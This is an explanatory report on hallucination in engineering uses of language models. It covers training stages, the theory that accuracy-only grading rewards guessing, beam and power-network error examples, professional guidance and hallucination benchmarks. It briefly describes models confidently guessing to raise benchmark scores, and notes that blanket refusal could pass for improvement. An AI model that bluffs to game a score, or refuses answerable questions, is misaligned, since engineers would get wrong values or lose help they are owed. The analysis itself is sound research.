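# Hallucination in language models used for engineering, and what domain fine-tuning and preference tuning do about it

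## What hallucination is and how language models are trained

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Engineers ask these models about design codes, component ratings, calculations and network data. The answers are nearly always fluent, but some are wrong. A hallucination is output that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the material in its input. The hallucination rate is the share of outputs that are hallucinations. The rate means little without its denominator, which might be all the questions or only those the model answered.

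### Factual errors and faithfulness errors

A language model makes a factuality error when it states something false about the world, and a faithfulness error when its output contradicts the text in its input or adds something that the text does not support. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) classifies a false claim as a factuality error regardless of the input, and an output inconsistent with its source as a faithfulness error even if it is true.

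*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about research papers and made a factual error in aeroacoustics. When asked about "BVI noise", the sound a helicopter rotor makes when a blade meets a vortex shed by another blade, the system expanded "BVI" as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction". It then discussed monopole terms, although the phenomenon relates to dipole terms. The explanation was internally consistent, so a reader from outside the field would have had little reason to doubt it.

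*PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) presents a hand-built power-engineering benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with reference answers. One question lists the branches of a network with seven buses (the nodes where lines, loads and generators meet) and asks which buses connect directly to bus 4. If a model includes bus 6 when the list has no branch between 4 and 6, it makes a faithfulness error, which can be detected from the prompt alone. Other questions in the same group name a standard IEEE test system, a published example grid, without listing its branches. The model then has to recall the network, and an invented branch is a factual error. The same wrong sentence can therefore be either kind of error, depending on the input.

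A reader can check an answer's faithfulness against the evidence the model was supposed to use, but checking its factuality requires what *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) calls an external oracle. In engineering, the oracle may be a standard, a datasheet, a measurement or a program that computes the physics.

Many papers use the older terms intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination but define them differently. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) defines an extrinsic hallucination as added content that nobody can verify against the source document. *HalluLens* (2025) defines it as content inconsistent with the model's training data. Under the second definition, an answer that matches the training data but that later events have made false is not a hallucination. This definition suits engineering poorly, though it may be a sensible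 way to decide which errors to blame on the model. A load factor from a superseded edition of a code is wrong for today's design, wherever the model got it.

A model can also abstain, which means answering "I don't know" or stating that the information is insufficient. One of the benchmark questions by Chowdhury and colleagues describes a lossless line between two buses with voltage magnitudes of 1.00 and 1.01 per unit (fractions of the rated voltage) and asks which way active power flows. On such a line, the direction depends on the phase angles at the two ends, which the question omits, so the model should abstain. The answer "from the higher voltage to the lower" sounds plausible but is unsupported. The benchmark also marks a model down for abstaining when the data suffice.

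### What each stage of training changes

A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and every stage of training adjusts them. The stages differ in the text developers use and in what counts as an improvement.

Pretraining is the first stage of training and, for most models, by far the largest. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) classes this as self-supervised learning, because the right answer is already in the text and no human labels it. Even DeepSeek R1, a model known for its extensive later training, used only 147,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model, according to *Reinforcement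 Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026).

A pretrained model does little except continue text. Lambert prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation starts with the correct name, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a remark about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later training stages, answers the same prompt in two sentences.

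Continued pretraining trains the model with the same objective on a narrower set of documents, such as standards, manuals and technical papers. The model becomes better at predicting that field's vocabulary, notation and typical values. This training does not label which sentences are true or teach the model to answer questions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example questions paired with the answers it should give. The model is still learning to predict the next token, and Lambert describes the effect as mostly teaching it to format its responses as answers. Because training works token by token, a wrong digit in a yield strength gets no more weight than a wrong word in the sentence around it, unless developers add that weight. Domain fine-tuning commonly means continued pretraining or SFT on one field's material.

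Adjusting every parameter takes a lot of memory, so many engineering projects use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. LoRA freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices. It replaces a d × d weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is d × r, A is r × d, and r is small. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, W has about 16.8 million entries while A and B together have 131,072, or 0.8% as many. B usually starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. The small r saves memory but also restricts the changes training can make to each matrix. Developers use LoRA for continued pretraining and preference tuning as well as for SFT.

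Preference tuning uses judgements of which of two or more whole answers is better, so the model gets a signal about what to avoid as well as what to imitate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and developers use their choices to train a second network, called a reward model, to score answers. They then train the language model to favour answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the answer pairs without a separate reward model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a related reinforcement learning method, scores several answers to the same question and compares each score with the group's average. The scores can come from an automatic check of the result.

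That negative signal matters for hallucination because the earlier training stages lack it. Pretraining uses only positive examples of fluent language, with no true or false labels, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out. SFT adds better examples, but they are also all positive. Preference tuning can pair a false answer with a true one and push the model away from the false one.

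### Why pretraining leaves false statements behind

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The same model would hardly ever misspell a common word. The paper's theory explains why training eliminates spelling errors but not factual errors like these.

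The argument turns generation into a yes-or-no problem. Imagine a test set in which half the statements are valid and half are random plausible errors, and call a statement valid whenever the language model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Any language model thus doubles as a classifier. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which classifies badly must also generate errors:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

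Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. For birthdays their ratio is tiny, since each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, where calibration is agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Pretraining tends to drive this weak form of miscalibration towards zero, so δ barely lowers the bound for a well-trained base model. A classifier can learn the patterns in spelling, so the bound on spelling errors is low. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out a date that is missing from its training text.

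How common are such facts? The theory estimates this from the share of training facts that appear exactly once, the singleton rate. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing: if many items in a sample turned up only once, many more probably exist that did not turn up at all. In its simple form the result is that a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts if 20% of them appear once in the training text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, had an earlier version, which did not allow for prompts or abstentions. The full bound in the 2025 paper subtracts some corrections:

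error rate ≥ (singleton rate) − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. With N at 100 million and 364 wrong answers, the two middle terms come to about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so the 20% becomes roughly 18%, less δ. With only a million examples the third term alone is nearly 12 points, and the guarantee is much weaker. The proof also assumes error-free training text. Real text has mistakes in it, and those can only make matters worse.

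The paper's examples are birthdays and dissertation titles, but the distinction also applies fairly well to engineering. Thousands of textbooks print the formula for bending stress in a beam. A particular pump's rated head at a given flow may appear in only one datasheet, and the settlement measured at a particular site in only one report. By this reasoning, a base model should be good on the formula and unreliable on the datasheet value, while sounding equally confident about both.

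Rare facts do not explain every hallucination. Book and article references usually appear in several places, so the theory predicts few errors on them, yet models are notorious for inventing them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the paper published in Nature, suggests that the network stores such records much less reliably than a database would. Models also make calculation errors that rare facts do not explain. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" even though the whole word was in the prompt, while a reasoning model from the same company counted correctly by spelling the word out. A wrong power-flow result may be the same sort of failure, which giving the model more facts would not fix.

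The theory also does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues note that a system that uses a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. The bound applies to calibrated base models, and later training can move a model away from calibration.

### Why grading rewards a guess

Finished models can abstain but rarely do, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to the way developers grade them. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined used this rule. The tenth, WildBench, gave some partial credit, but its rubric could still score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

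In an example OpenAI gives from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. A hallucination rate is also ambiguous unless its denominator is stated. The newer model's wrong answers were 26% of all questions but 54% of the questions it answered.

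The proposed repair is to charge for mistakes. Choose a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by (1 − t) turns this into p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. The expected score is therefore positive, and answering is worthwhile, exactly when p exceeds t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2 here, which the Nature version corrects.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, and one with a 70% chance has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2.

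| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% likely to be right | If 80% likely | If 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 4 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The top row is ordinary accuracy grading, where every guess has a positive value. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of systems that fetch documents before answering, uses the penalty of 4, so a guess breaks even at 80% confidence. Applied to the SimpleQA figures above, a penalty of 3 gives o4-mini −2.01 points per question and gpt-5-thinking-mini −0.56. This reverses their order under accuracy grading, and both would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. However, neither model was told about the penalty, so the comparison describes their default behaviour, not their ability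 to follow a rule.

Kalai and colleagues tested that ability in February 2026 on four frontier models by writing the scoring rule into each of 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. The researchers also tried a simple remedy, in which the model generates two answers, keeps the first if the two agree, and otherwise abstains. With no scoring rule in the prompt, this cut errors but lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, so a developer watching an accuracy leaderboard would have rejected it. With a stated penalty of 1, the remedy raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55. The experiment shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the hallucination in current models comes from developers responding to it.

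Setting the threshold t requires judging the consequences of a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues remark that a made-up acronym does less harm than a hallucinated capacity limit for an elevator, and that overestimating the capacity on a sign is worse than making a small mistake when helping a student. A single threshold cannot reflect these differences because it penalises every wrong answer equally, but whoever sets it must decide how confident a model should be before it answers.

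### Two expectations

This account of where false statements come from raises two hopes for engineering models. The first is that domain fine-tuning will supply missing knowledge. If a model outputs a made-up clause or material value because the fact was rare or absent in its pretraining data, training it on the standards and papers that contain the fact, repeatedly if necessary, should correct the error.

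The hope rests on an assumption about when a model acquires its knowledge. Lambert discusses a well-known hypothesis that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training mainly selects the format in which that knowledge is expressed. He rejects this hypothesis for the large, expensive training runs behind frontier models. He thinks a weaker version, that later training draws out what the base model already contains, is likely to hold for lighter recipes that specialize a model. A typical engineering project uses one of these lighter recipes, with a modest set of documents and a LoRA update. Calculation errors, however, are not caused by missing knowledge.

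The other hope is that preference tuning will teach accuracy and restraint. OpenAI's published specification for its models ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Comparisons between answers can express that ranking directly, unlike next-token prediction. But Lambert describes preference tuning as largely about style, which suggests it could instead produce a model that sounds more careful and is wrong just as often. The result will depend on which answers are rewarded, and therefore on whether the person or program judging them can tell a correct engineering answer from a false one.

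## Why a fluent error is dangerous where physics sets hard limits

Many engineering answers have to satisfy a hard constraint, a condition that must be met exactly or within a set tolerance. For example, the forces at a beam's supports must balance the load on it, and a floor beam must sag no further than the design code allows. One wrong number can violate such a constraint while the rest of the answer stays the same. Whether a reader notices the error depends largely on which constraint it violates.

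### Six kinds of engineering error

| What the error breaks | Example | Can a reader notice it from the text alone? |
|---|---|---|
| A conservation law | Support forces that do not add up to the load | Often, if the answer gives every term |
| A limit set by a standard | A beam that passes a check it should fail | Only if the limit and all the inputs are correct in the text |
| Network or assembly topology | A power line between two buses that have none | Only if the prompt lists the connections |
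| Material compatibility | A coating that damages the metal under it | Only if the reader already knows the pair |
| Units | A value in mm⁴ used as if it were in cm⁴ | Usually, if the conversion factor is large |
| The edition in force | A clause from a superseded edition | Rarely, because the clause was once correct |

Conservation errors are the easiest to catch, but a single sum may not reveal them. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis*, asked Meta's open model Llama-3.3 70B for the support forces of 10-metre beams, running each problem 500 times. In one wrong answer, the model split the load equally between the two supports even though it stood directly over one of them. A 10 kN load at the end of the span would then put 5 kN on each support. The vertical forces add up, so checking only those finds no error,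 but the turning effects do not balance. About the unloaded support, the load contributes 10 kN × 10 m = 100 kNm, while the support beneath the load resists with only 5 kN × 10 m = 50 kNm.

In another answer the model got both magnitudes right but pointed a force down instead of up. On beams supported at both ends, it was right in 87.1% of runs with a single point load and in 75.8% when the researchers added a load along the full span. With the same combination of loads on a beam that overhangs its support, it was right in less than 10% of runs for some load positions. Current models calculate far better, so these rates are out of date, but the mistakes are good examples of what a reader has to look for.

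Unit errors often produce absurd results. Confusing mm⁴ with cm⁴ changes a value by a factor of 10,000, so the calculated sag of a beam that should sag 10 mm becomes a thousandth of a millimetre or a hundred metres. Errors involving small conversion factors are more dangerous because the wrong result looks as plausible as the right one. For example, mixing up the US short ton (907 kg) and the metric tonne (1,000 kg) changes a load by about 10%.

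A topology error can leave every line of algebra correct. For example, a beam with rigidly fixed ends deflects a fifth as much under a uniform load as the same beam on simple supports. An answer that assumes the wrong connection is therefore off by a factor of five, and the reader needs the drawing to spot the error.

Material compatibility depends on which materials are paired, and few people remember every pair. NASA's *Corrosion Protection for Space Flight Hardware* (2022) includes a table of metals that can safely touch in seawater. Errors from using an old edition of the standard are hard to spot. NASA first issued it in 2012, and the 2022 revision added an environment class for crew compartments. An answer based on the 2012 text would omit that class and still match a genuine NASA standard word for word. Looking up the standard might not help, because the GlobalSpec catalogue still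 marks the 2012 edition "Most Current".

The newest edition is not always the right one either. NASA applies the latest issue of each document its standard cites unless the standard designates a particular version, as it does with revision E of a specification on baking steel parts.

### One wrong number in a beam calculation

A model can misquote a limit, or it can quote the limit correctly and compare it with a wrong value. The result then looks like a finished check. Suppose an engineer asks whether a steel beam is stiff enough. The beam is simply supported, meaning that it rests on a support at each end and can rotate there. It spans L = 6 m and carries a load w of 10 kN per metre, and the stiffness of the steel, E, is 200 GPa. The remaining input is the second moment of area, I, which measures how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending. The model recalls a value of 8,000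 cm⁴. The deflection at mid-span is

5wL⁴/(384EI)

In newtons and millimetres, this is

5 × 10 × 6,000⁴ / (384 × 200,000 × 80,000,000) = 10.5 mm

The deflection limit is L/360, or 16.7 mm, so the beam passes with more than a third of the allowance to spare. But if the section's true second moment of area is 4,500 cm⁴, the deflection is 18.75 mm and the beam fails, even though the prose and algebra are the same in both cases.

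An engineer who redoes this calculation will find the formula, the arithmetic, the units and the limit all correct. Both values of I are ordinary for a steel beam, so the engineer can find the error only by looking up I in a table of section properties. The theory of rare facts predicts this combination of a correct formula and a wrong value.

The harm also depends on where the limit lies. Deflection is inversely proportional to I, so the beam passes only if I is at least 5,063 cm⁴. If the true value were 6,000 cm⁴, the recalled figure would still be a third too high, but the deflection would be 14.1 mm and the conclusion would be right. A benchmark that scores the recalled value would count a hallucination in both cases, though only one leads to a bad design.

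A beam that fails this check will not necessarily collapse. The largest bending moment is wL²/8 = 45 kNm. In a section 250 mm deep, with the true I, the stress is 125 MPa, well below the 275 MPa at which a common grade of structural steel yields. The floor would sag too much and might crack its finishes. But with the recalled value of I, the calculated stress would be 70 MPa, too low by the same factor of 1.8, and a beam designed closer to its strength would have less margin for that error.

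### A nickel-plated titanium fastener

In one case from aircraft manufacturing, the error was in the choice of material. In *LLM Evaluation Based on Aerospace Manufacturing Expertise*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked a leading commercial model, which they do not name, how to treat the surface of titanium fasteners for the Boeing 787 fuselage. It recommended a 15–20 µm coating of electroless nickel, which is deposited chemically without an electric current. The researchers object that this risks hydrogen embrittlement, in which absorbed hydrogen makes the metal brittle, and state that the advice violates three standards.

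Two of the three references do not match the published records. According to the paper, clause 5.3 of the Chinese aviation standard HB 8752-2023 has banned nickel plating on titanium fasteners since December 2023. The ChineseStandard.net catalogue lists HB 8752-2023 as the *General specification for molybdenum disulfide coating on fasteners for aircraft use* (2023), which took effect in July 2024. A second catalogue, Code of China, describes it the same way. Such a specification could in principle contain a clause about nickel, but its subject and date differ from those in the paper.

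The paper also cites a hydrogen limit from Revision B of NASA's corrosion standard, dated 2021, but NASA did not approve Revision A until March 2022 and lists it as the active version. The paper attributes a ±5% tolerance on coating thickness to the third reference, AS9100D, which is a quality-management standard and unlikely to contain such a tolerance.

The paper's risk estimate is implausible as written. It multiplies 0.32 by 0.18 by a million to get 57,600 per hour. If these are failures, that is 16 every second. The paper compares this with a rate it treats as acceptable, 500 per hour, but no aircraft could survive that either.

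Nickel plating may still be bad advice here, since hydrogen embrittlement is a real concern with titanium. But this is one answer from one unnamed model, and the stated grounds for calling it a violation are unreliable. Like a hallucinated answer, each reference gives a plausible number, clause or date, and a reader has to search the catalogues to find the mismatch.

Liu, Cui and colleagues provide better evidence in the paper's larger test, which gave eleven models 2,480 multiple-choice questions with six options each. Models gained 1 point for every correct option they chose and lost 3 for every wrong one. The best model answered 52.7% of the assembly questions perfectly, but 42.9% of the materials questions. Three models averaged below zero on materials, a lower score than they would have received for leaving every question blank.

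The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably score higher. Another model wrote the questions and the answer key, and experts reviewed only about 300 of them, so some apparent errors may be errors in the key. The researchers leave fine-tuning to future work.

### Real failures and who answers for them

The published examples of dangerous engineering output from language models come from tests and imagined scenarios. Investigators do not appear to have traced any documented engineering failure to a hallucinated value. Even a warning from CMAA, an association of construction managers, uses an invented case in which an AI system mislabels a truck's red beacon in a site photograph as "police presence" and records an accident that never happened. The lack of real cases may mean that engineers' checks are working, or that nobody records whether a wrong number came from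 a model.

Similar errors from other sources have reached real projects. Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures (CROSS) lets engineers report safety concerns in confidence. Its *Incorrect steel section properties in structural analysis software* (2026) describes an engineer who found wrong data for a steel section in a design program's database. The error is like the one in the beam example, except that the wrong data came from a database instead of a model's memory. A database returns the same wrong value to everyone until somebody corrects it, but a model can give different values on different runs, so one report may not lead to a fix.

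CROSS's *Unconservative design of flat slab* describes an older case in which a designer modelled a blockwork wall on a concrete slab as if the wall were concrete. A concrete wall can span like a deep beam and take load off the slab below, but blockwork cannot do this in the same way. The builders completed the slab before anyone noticed the error. According to Livesey in *CROSS Safety Reporting Examples*, the slab had half the reinforcement it needed, and the repair involved a steel beam. CROSS's *Risks associated with using outdated design software* (2025) describes a problem similar to edition errors, in which old programs may give unsafe results.

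Professional bodies hold engineers responsible for their work whatever tools they use. Engineers and Geoscientists British Columbia's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024) states that professionals remain responsible for their work even when AI generates it. *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), from the Alberta regulator APEGA, likewise says that engineers who use AI must still meet their ethical and professional obligations. In Newfoundland and Labrador, PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (May 2026) supports "responsible, transparent, and confident use" and accepts that AI tools are already part of practice. The American Society of Civil Engineers adopted a policy in 2024 that AI cannot replace professional judgement, according to *Engineering Ethics in the Age of AI*, a summary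 by the training provider PDH-Pro.

Advice on what to use the tools for is less consistent. Engineering New Zealand's *AI in professional practice* calls AI an assistant, not a decision-maker, but its list of suitable tasks includes repetitive calculations and checks for overlooked code clauses. Britain's Institution of Structural Engineers warns of arithmetic mistakes, misapplied units, invented clauses and overconfidence. It had ChatGPT write that list of risks in June 2025 and then verified it, a fair example of how these bodies want work divided between AI and engineers.

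An engineer's responsibility for a design protects the public only if the engineer's check can find the error. In the beam example, an engineer who only reads every line and repeats the arithmetic will approve a beam that fails. The engineer also has to look up the section property and every other value the model recalled. That takes time, and the more often the model is wrong, the less time it saves.

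### How much hallucination a domain should tolerate

Making engineers responsible does not settle how unreliable a tool can be and still be worth using. *Maximum Hallucination Standards for Domain-Specific Large Language Models* (Lu, 2025) treats this as an economic problem, borrowing methods from research on fuel-economy standards. A model that hallucinates less costs more to develop, so the best level of hallucination balances that cost against the harm from errors. The harm varies by field, so users may tolerate no hallucination in medicine but accept a good deal when brainstorming.

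The buyer in Lu's model is an entrepreneur who chooses a general-purpose language model to fine-tune for one domain. The value of a product to this buyer is

U = δ − αP − θH + ε

where δ is its overall quality, P its price, H its tendency to hallucinate and ε the buyer's individual taste. The weights α and θ depend on the domain, and θ/α is the amount of money the buyer would pay to reduce H by one unit. Hallucinations also spread misinformation to other people, at a cost of ζ per unit. If c(H) is the cost of developing a model with hallucination level H, the best level satisfies

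−c′(H) = θ/α + ζ

The left side is the cost of removing a little more hallucination, and the right side is the benefit to the buyer and to everyone else. Both benefits depend on the domain, so the best level does too.

Lu gives no numbers, but a made-up cost curve shows how the condition works. Let c(H) = 100/H, with H in per cent. Then −c′(H) = 100/H², and the best level is 10/√(θ/α + ζ). If the combined harm, θ/α + ζ, is 1 per percentage point in brainstorming and 100 in structural checks, the best levels are 10% and 1%. A hundredfold increase in harm lowers the best level only tenfold, because each further reduction costs more than the last.

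Lu's case for regulation rests partly on buyers who underestimate the problem. When they choose a product, they multiply θ by an awareness factor ρ between 0 (unaware) and 1 (fully aware), so they spend too little on accuracy. Lu finds that a legal maximum on H benefits these buyers and reduces the harm to others. It also changes prices and the choice of products, which buyers may see as a gain or a loss. A maximum can do net harm if it is so strict that the added cost outweighs the benefits.

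Several of the assumptions fit engineering badly. One is that each unit of hallucination does the same damage within a domain, but in the beam example the damage depends on whether the true I is above or below 5,063 cm⁴. Using one hallucination level for a whole domain also groups a summary of a site meeting with a strength check. Another assumption is that buyers become fully aware of hallucinations once they use the product, but an engineer may never learn that a section property was wrong if the floor sags only a little. The buyer goes on to fine-tune the model, but the equations have no term for the effect of fine-tuning on H.

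The model also assumes that H is known. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (2025) argues that little scientific work has tried to measure hallucination comprehensively, and that measurements are not valid unless domain experts help create the test data. Without such measurements, a regulator could not tell whether a language model meets its domain's limit, and a developer could not tell whether fine-tuning has brought it closer.

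## Measuring the hallucination rate before and after training

To find out whether training reduced hallucination, a developer compares the model's hallucination rate before and after. The rate can fall or rise for the same answers depending on the denominator, so the developer has to choose the denominator before looking at the results.

### Three denominators

Suppose we give two models the same 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 35 wrong, and abstains on 5. Model B gets 55 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 35.

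| Wrong answers as a share of | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 35/100 = 35% | 10/100 = 10% |
| Questions the model attempted | 35/95 = 36.8% | 10/65 = 15.4% |
| Questions it did not answer correctly | 35/40 = 87.5% | 10/45 = 22.2% |

A firm can use wrong answers as a share of all questions to estimate how many to expect for every hundred questions its engineers ask. The share of attempts that are wrong is the chance that an answer on the screen is wrong. Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly measures how often the model guesses when it lacks the right answer.

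Model B has the lower rate on every row, but the rates can move in opposite directions. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model many new facts, so that it goes from 40 right answers, 30 wrong answers and 30 abstentions to 70, 20 and 10. Wrong answers fall from 30% to 20% of all questions and from 43% to 22% of attempts. But they rise from 50% to 67% of the questions not answered correctly, because the model now guesses on most of the questions it still cannot answer.

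The last rate can fall even when training damages a model. If the model goes from 60 right, 20 wrong and 20 abstentions to 20 right, 20 wrong and 60 abstentions, the rate halves from 50% to 25%, although the model gives as many wrong answers as before and has lost two-thirds of its correct ones. A developer who publishes the counts of right, partly right, wrong and missing answers lets readers calculate whichever rate they need.

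### AA-Omniscience

The best-known current hallucination ranking uses the third denominator. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and measures what models can recall without documents or tools. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define the rate as

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

where i is the number of incorrect answers, p the number of partially correct ones and a the number of abstentions. With c correct answers, the benchmark's main score is

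net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

This is the scoring rule that deducts 1 point for a wrong answer, so guessing raises a model's expected score only when its confidence is above 50%. A model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the original test.

The prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. In one question, the model must give the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. An answer of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect. Another language model grades the answers. Its original instructions require numbers to match to the last significant figure, but one of the worked examples accepts a height of 1.75 m where the reference is 1.73 m. An engineering test needs a stated tolerance for each quantity, because a 2 cm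 error might be harmless in a pipe length and serious in a bearing clearance.

In the 2025 results, the comparison between two models depends on the denominator. On questions that the researchers had selected to be hard, OpenAI's GPT-5, at a high reasoning setting, answered 39% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, measured as a share of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Anthropic's smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% correctly and had a rate of 26%, about a third of GPT-5's. As a share of all questions, wrong answers come to 0.81 × 61 = 49% for GPT-5 and 0.26 × 84 = 22% for Haiku. But Haiku attempted far fewer questions. Leaving partially correct answers aside, about 58% of its attempts were wrong, against 56% for GPT-5.

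Artificial Analysis replaced this question set in October 2026. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had published, and corrected others. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum setting, leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference between those figures is the share of all questions it answered wrongly, about 12%. It abstained or gave partially correct answers on another 9% or so. Its hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, is therefore roughly 12/21, or 57%.

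Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%. MiniCPM5-1B, another tiny model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier leaderboard for the old questions, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. A model can reach that rate while answering almost no questions correctly. With 5 right answers, 1 wrong and 94 abstentions, its rate would be 1/95, or 1.1%.

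A lower hallucination rate is better evidence of improvement when accuracy has not fallen. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's accuracy was also 4 points higher. If accuracy had risen from 55% to 59%, for example, wrong answers would have fallen from 41% to 21% of all questions.

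None of these figures is specific to engineering. Artificial Analysis groups engineering with science and mathematics, and its domain chart colours each model's score relative to the others. Rankings change between domains. In the 2025 test, Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall. A developer cannot use the published sample of the original questions to measure engineering alone, because Jackson and colleagues warn that it is too small for reliable results by domain. The benchmark can help a developer choose a base model, but measuring how often that model invents clause numbers requires a separate test.

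### PS-HalluBench

PS-HalluBench, by Chowdhury and colleagues, is a hallucination test for power engineering with 200 questions, 40 in each of five categories. Two of the researchers independently prepared reference answers, using numerical solvers for the calculations, and compared them. Ten models each answered every question once, without tools or documents.

| Category | What the model has to do | Correct, all ten models | 95% interval | Correct, GPT-5.4 |
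|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Calculate a quantity to within 2%, or find the best decision, such as where to place generators | 31.00% | 23.8–38.3% | 60.0% |
| Topology | Work out or recall how a network is connected | 30.00% | 22.3–38.0% | 70.0% |
| Constraints | Find the violations of voltage, line-loading and generator limits | 21.75% | 18.0–25.5% | 62.5% |
| False premise | Reject a wrong assumption and accept a valid one | 55.25% | 47.3–63.3% | 87.5% |
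| Abstention | Answer when the data suffice and abstain when they do not | 58.75% | 49.5–67.8% | 87.5% |
| All | | 39.35% | 36.0–42.7% | 73.5% |

The researchers tried to keep the test itself from introducing errors. In early trials, limits of 2,000 and 8,000 tokens cut some answers short, so they raised the limit to 16,384, and no answer in the final test was cut short. Two of the researchers graded all 2,000 answers without knowing which model had written each one. They agreed on 97.85% and settled the other 43 by discussion.

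Results were worst on constraint checks, the questions closest to a real design check. The model has to work out the voltages and flows in the network, compare them with the limits and name every violation. It fails if it misses one, reports one that does not exist or names the wrong component. The grading covers only the conclusion, so it does not distinguish between miscalculating a voltage and misjudging the limit.

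The abstention score combines two kinds of question on which the models performed very differently. They were right on 77.89% of the 19 answerable questions but only 41.43% of the 21 unanswerable ones. The combined 58.75% is close to the 52.5% that a model would get by abstaining every time. The false-premise category is similarly imbalanced, with 32 of its 40 premises invalid. A developer should therefore report the two kinds of question separately, because otherwise training that makes a model refuse everything could look like an improvement.

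Unlike AA-Omniscience prompts, PS-HalluBench prompts do not invite the model to abstain. The 41.43% was measured without such an invitation, so telling models to abstain when data are missing might raise it. Unnecessary abstentions also count as failures, so subtracting 39.35% from 100% does not give a hallucination rate.

The overall average depends heavily on which models the researchers chose. Six of the ten have about 12 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards. GPT-5.4 scored 73.5%, GPT-5.1 61.0% and the open model Qwen3.5-27B 55.0%. Larger models did not always score higher, since a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model got 35.5% and Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 got 21.5%. The test included no Claude or Gemini model and no GPT model after 5.4, so the best current models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 and GPT-6 Astra, would probably score higher than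 any model in the table.

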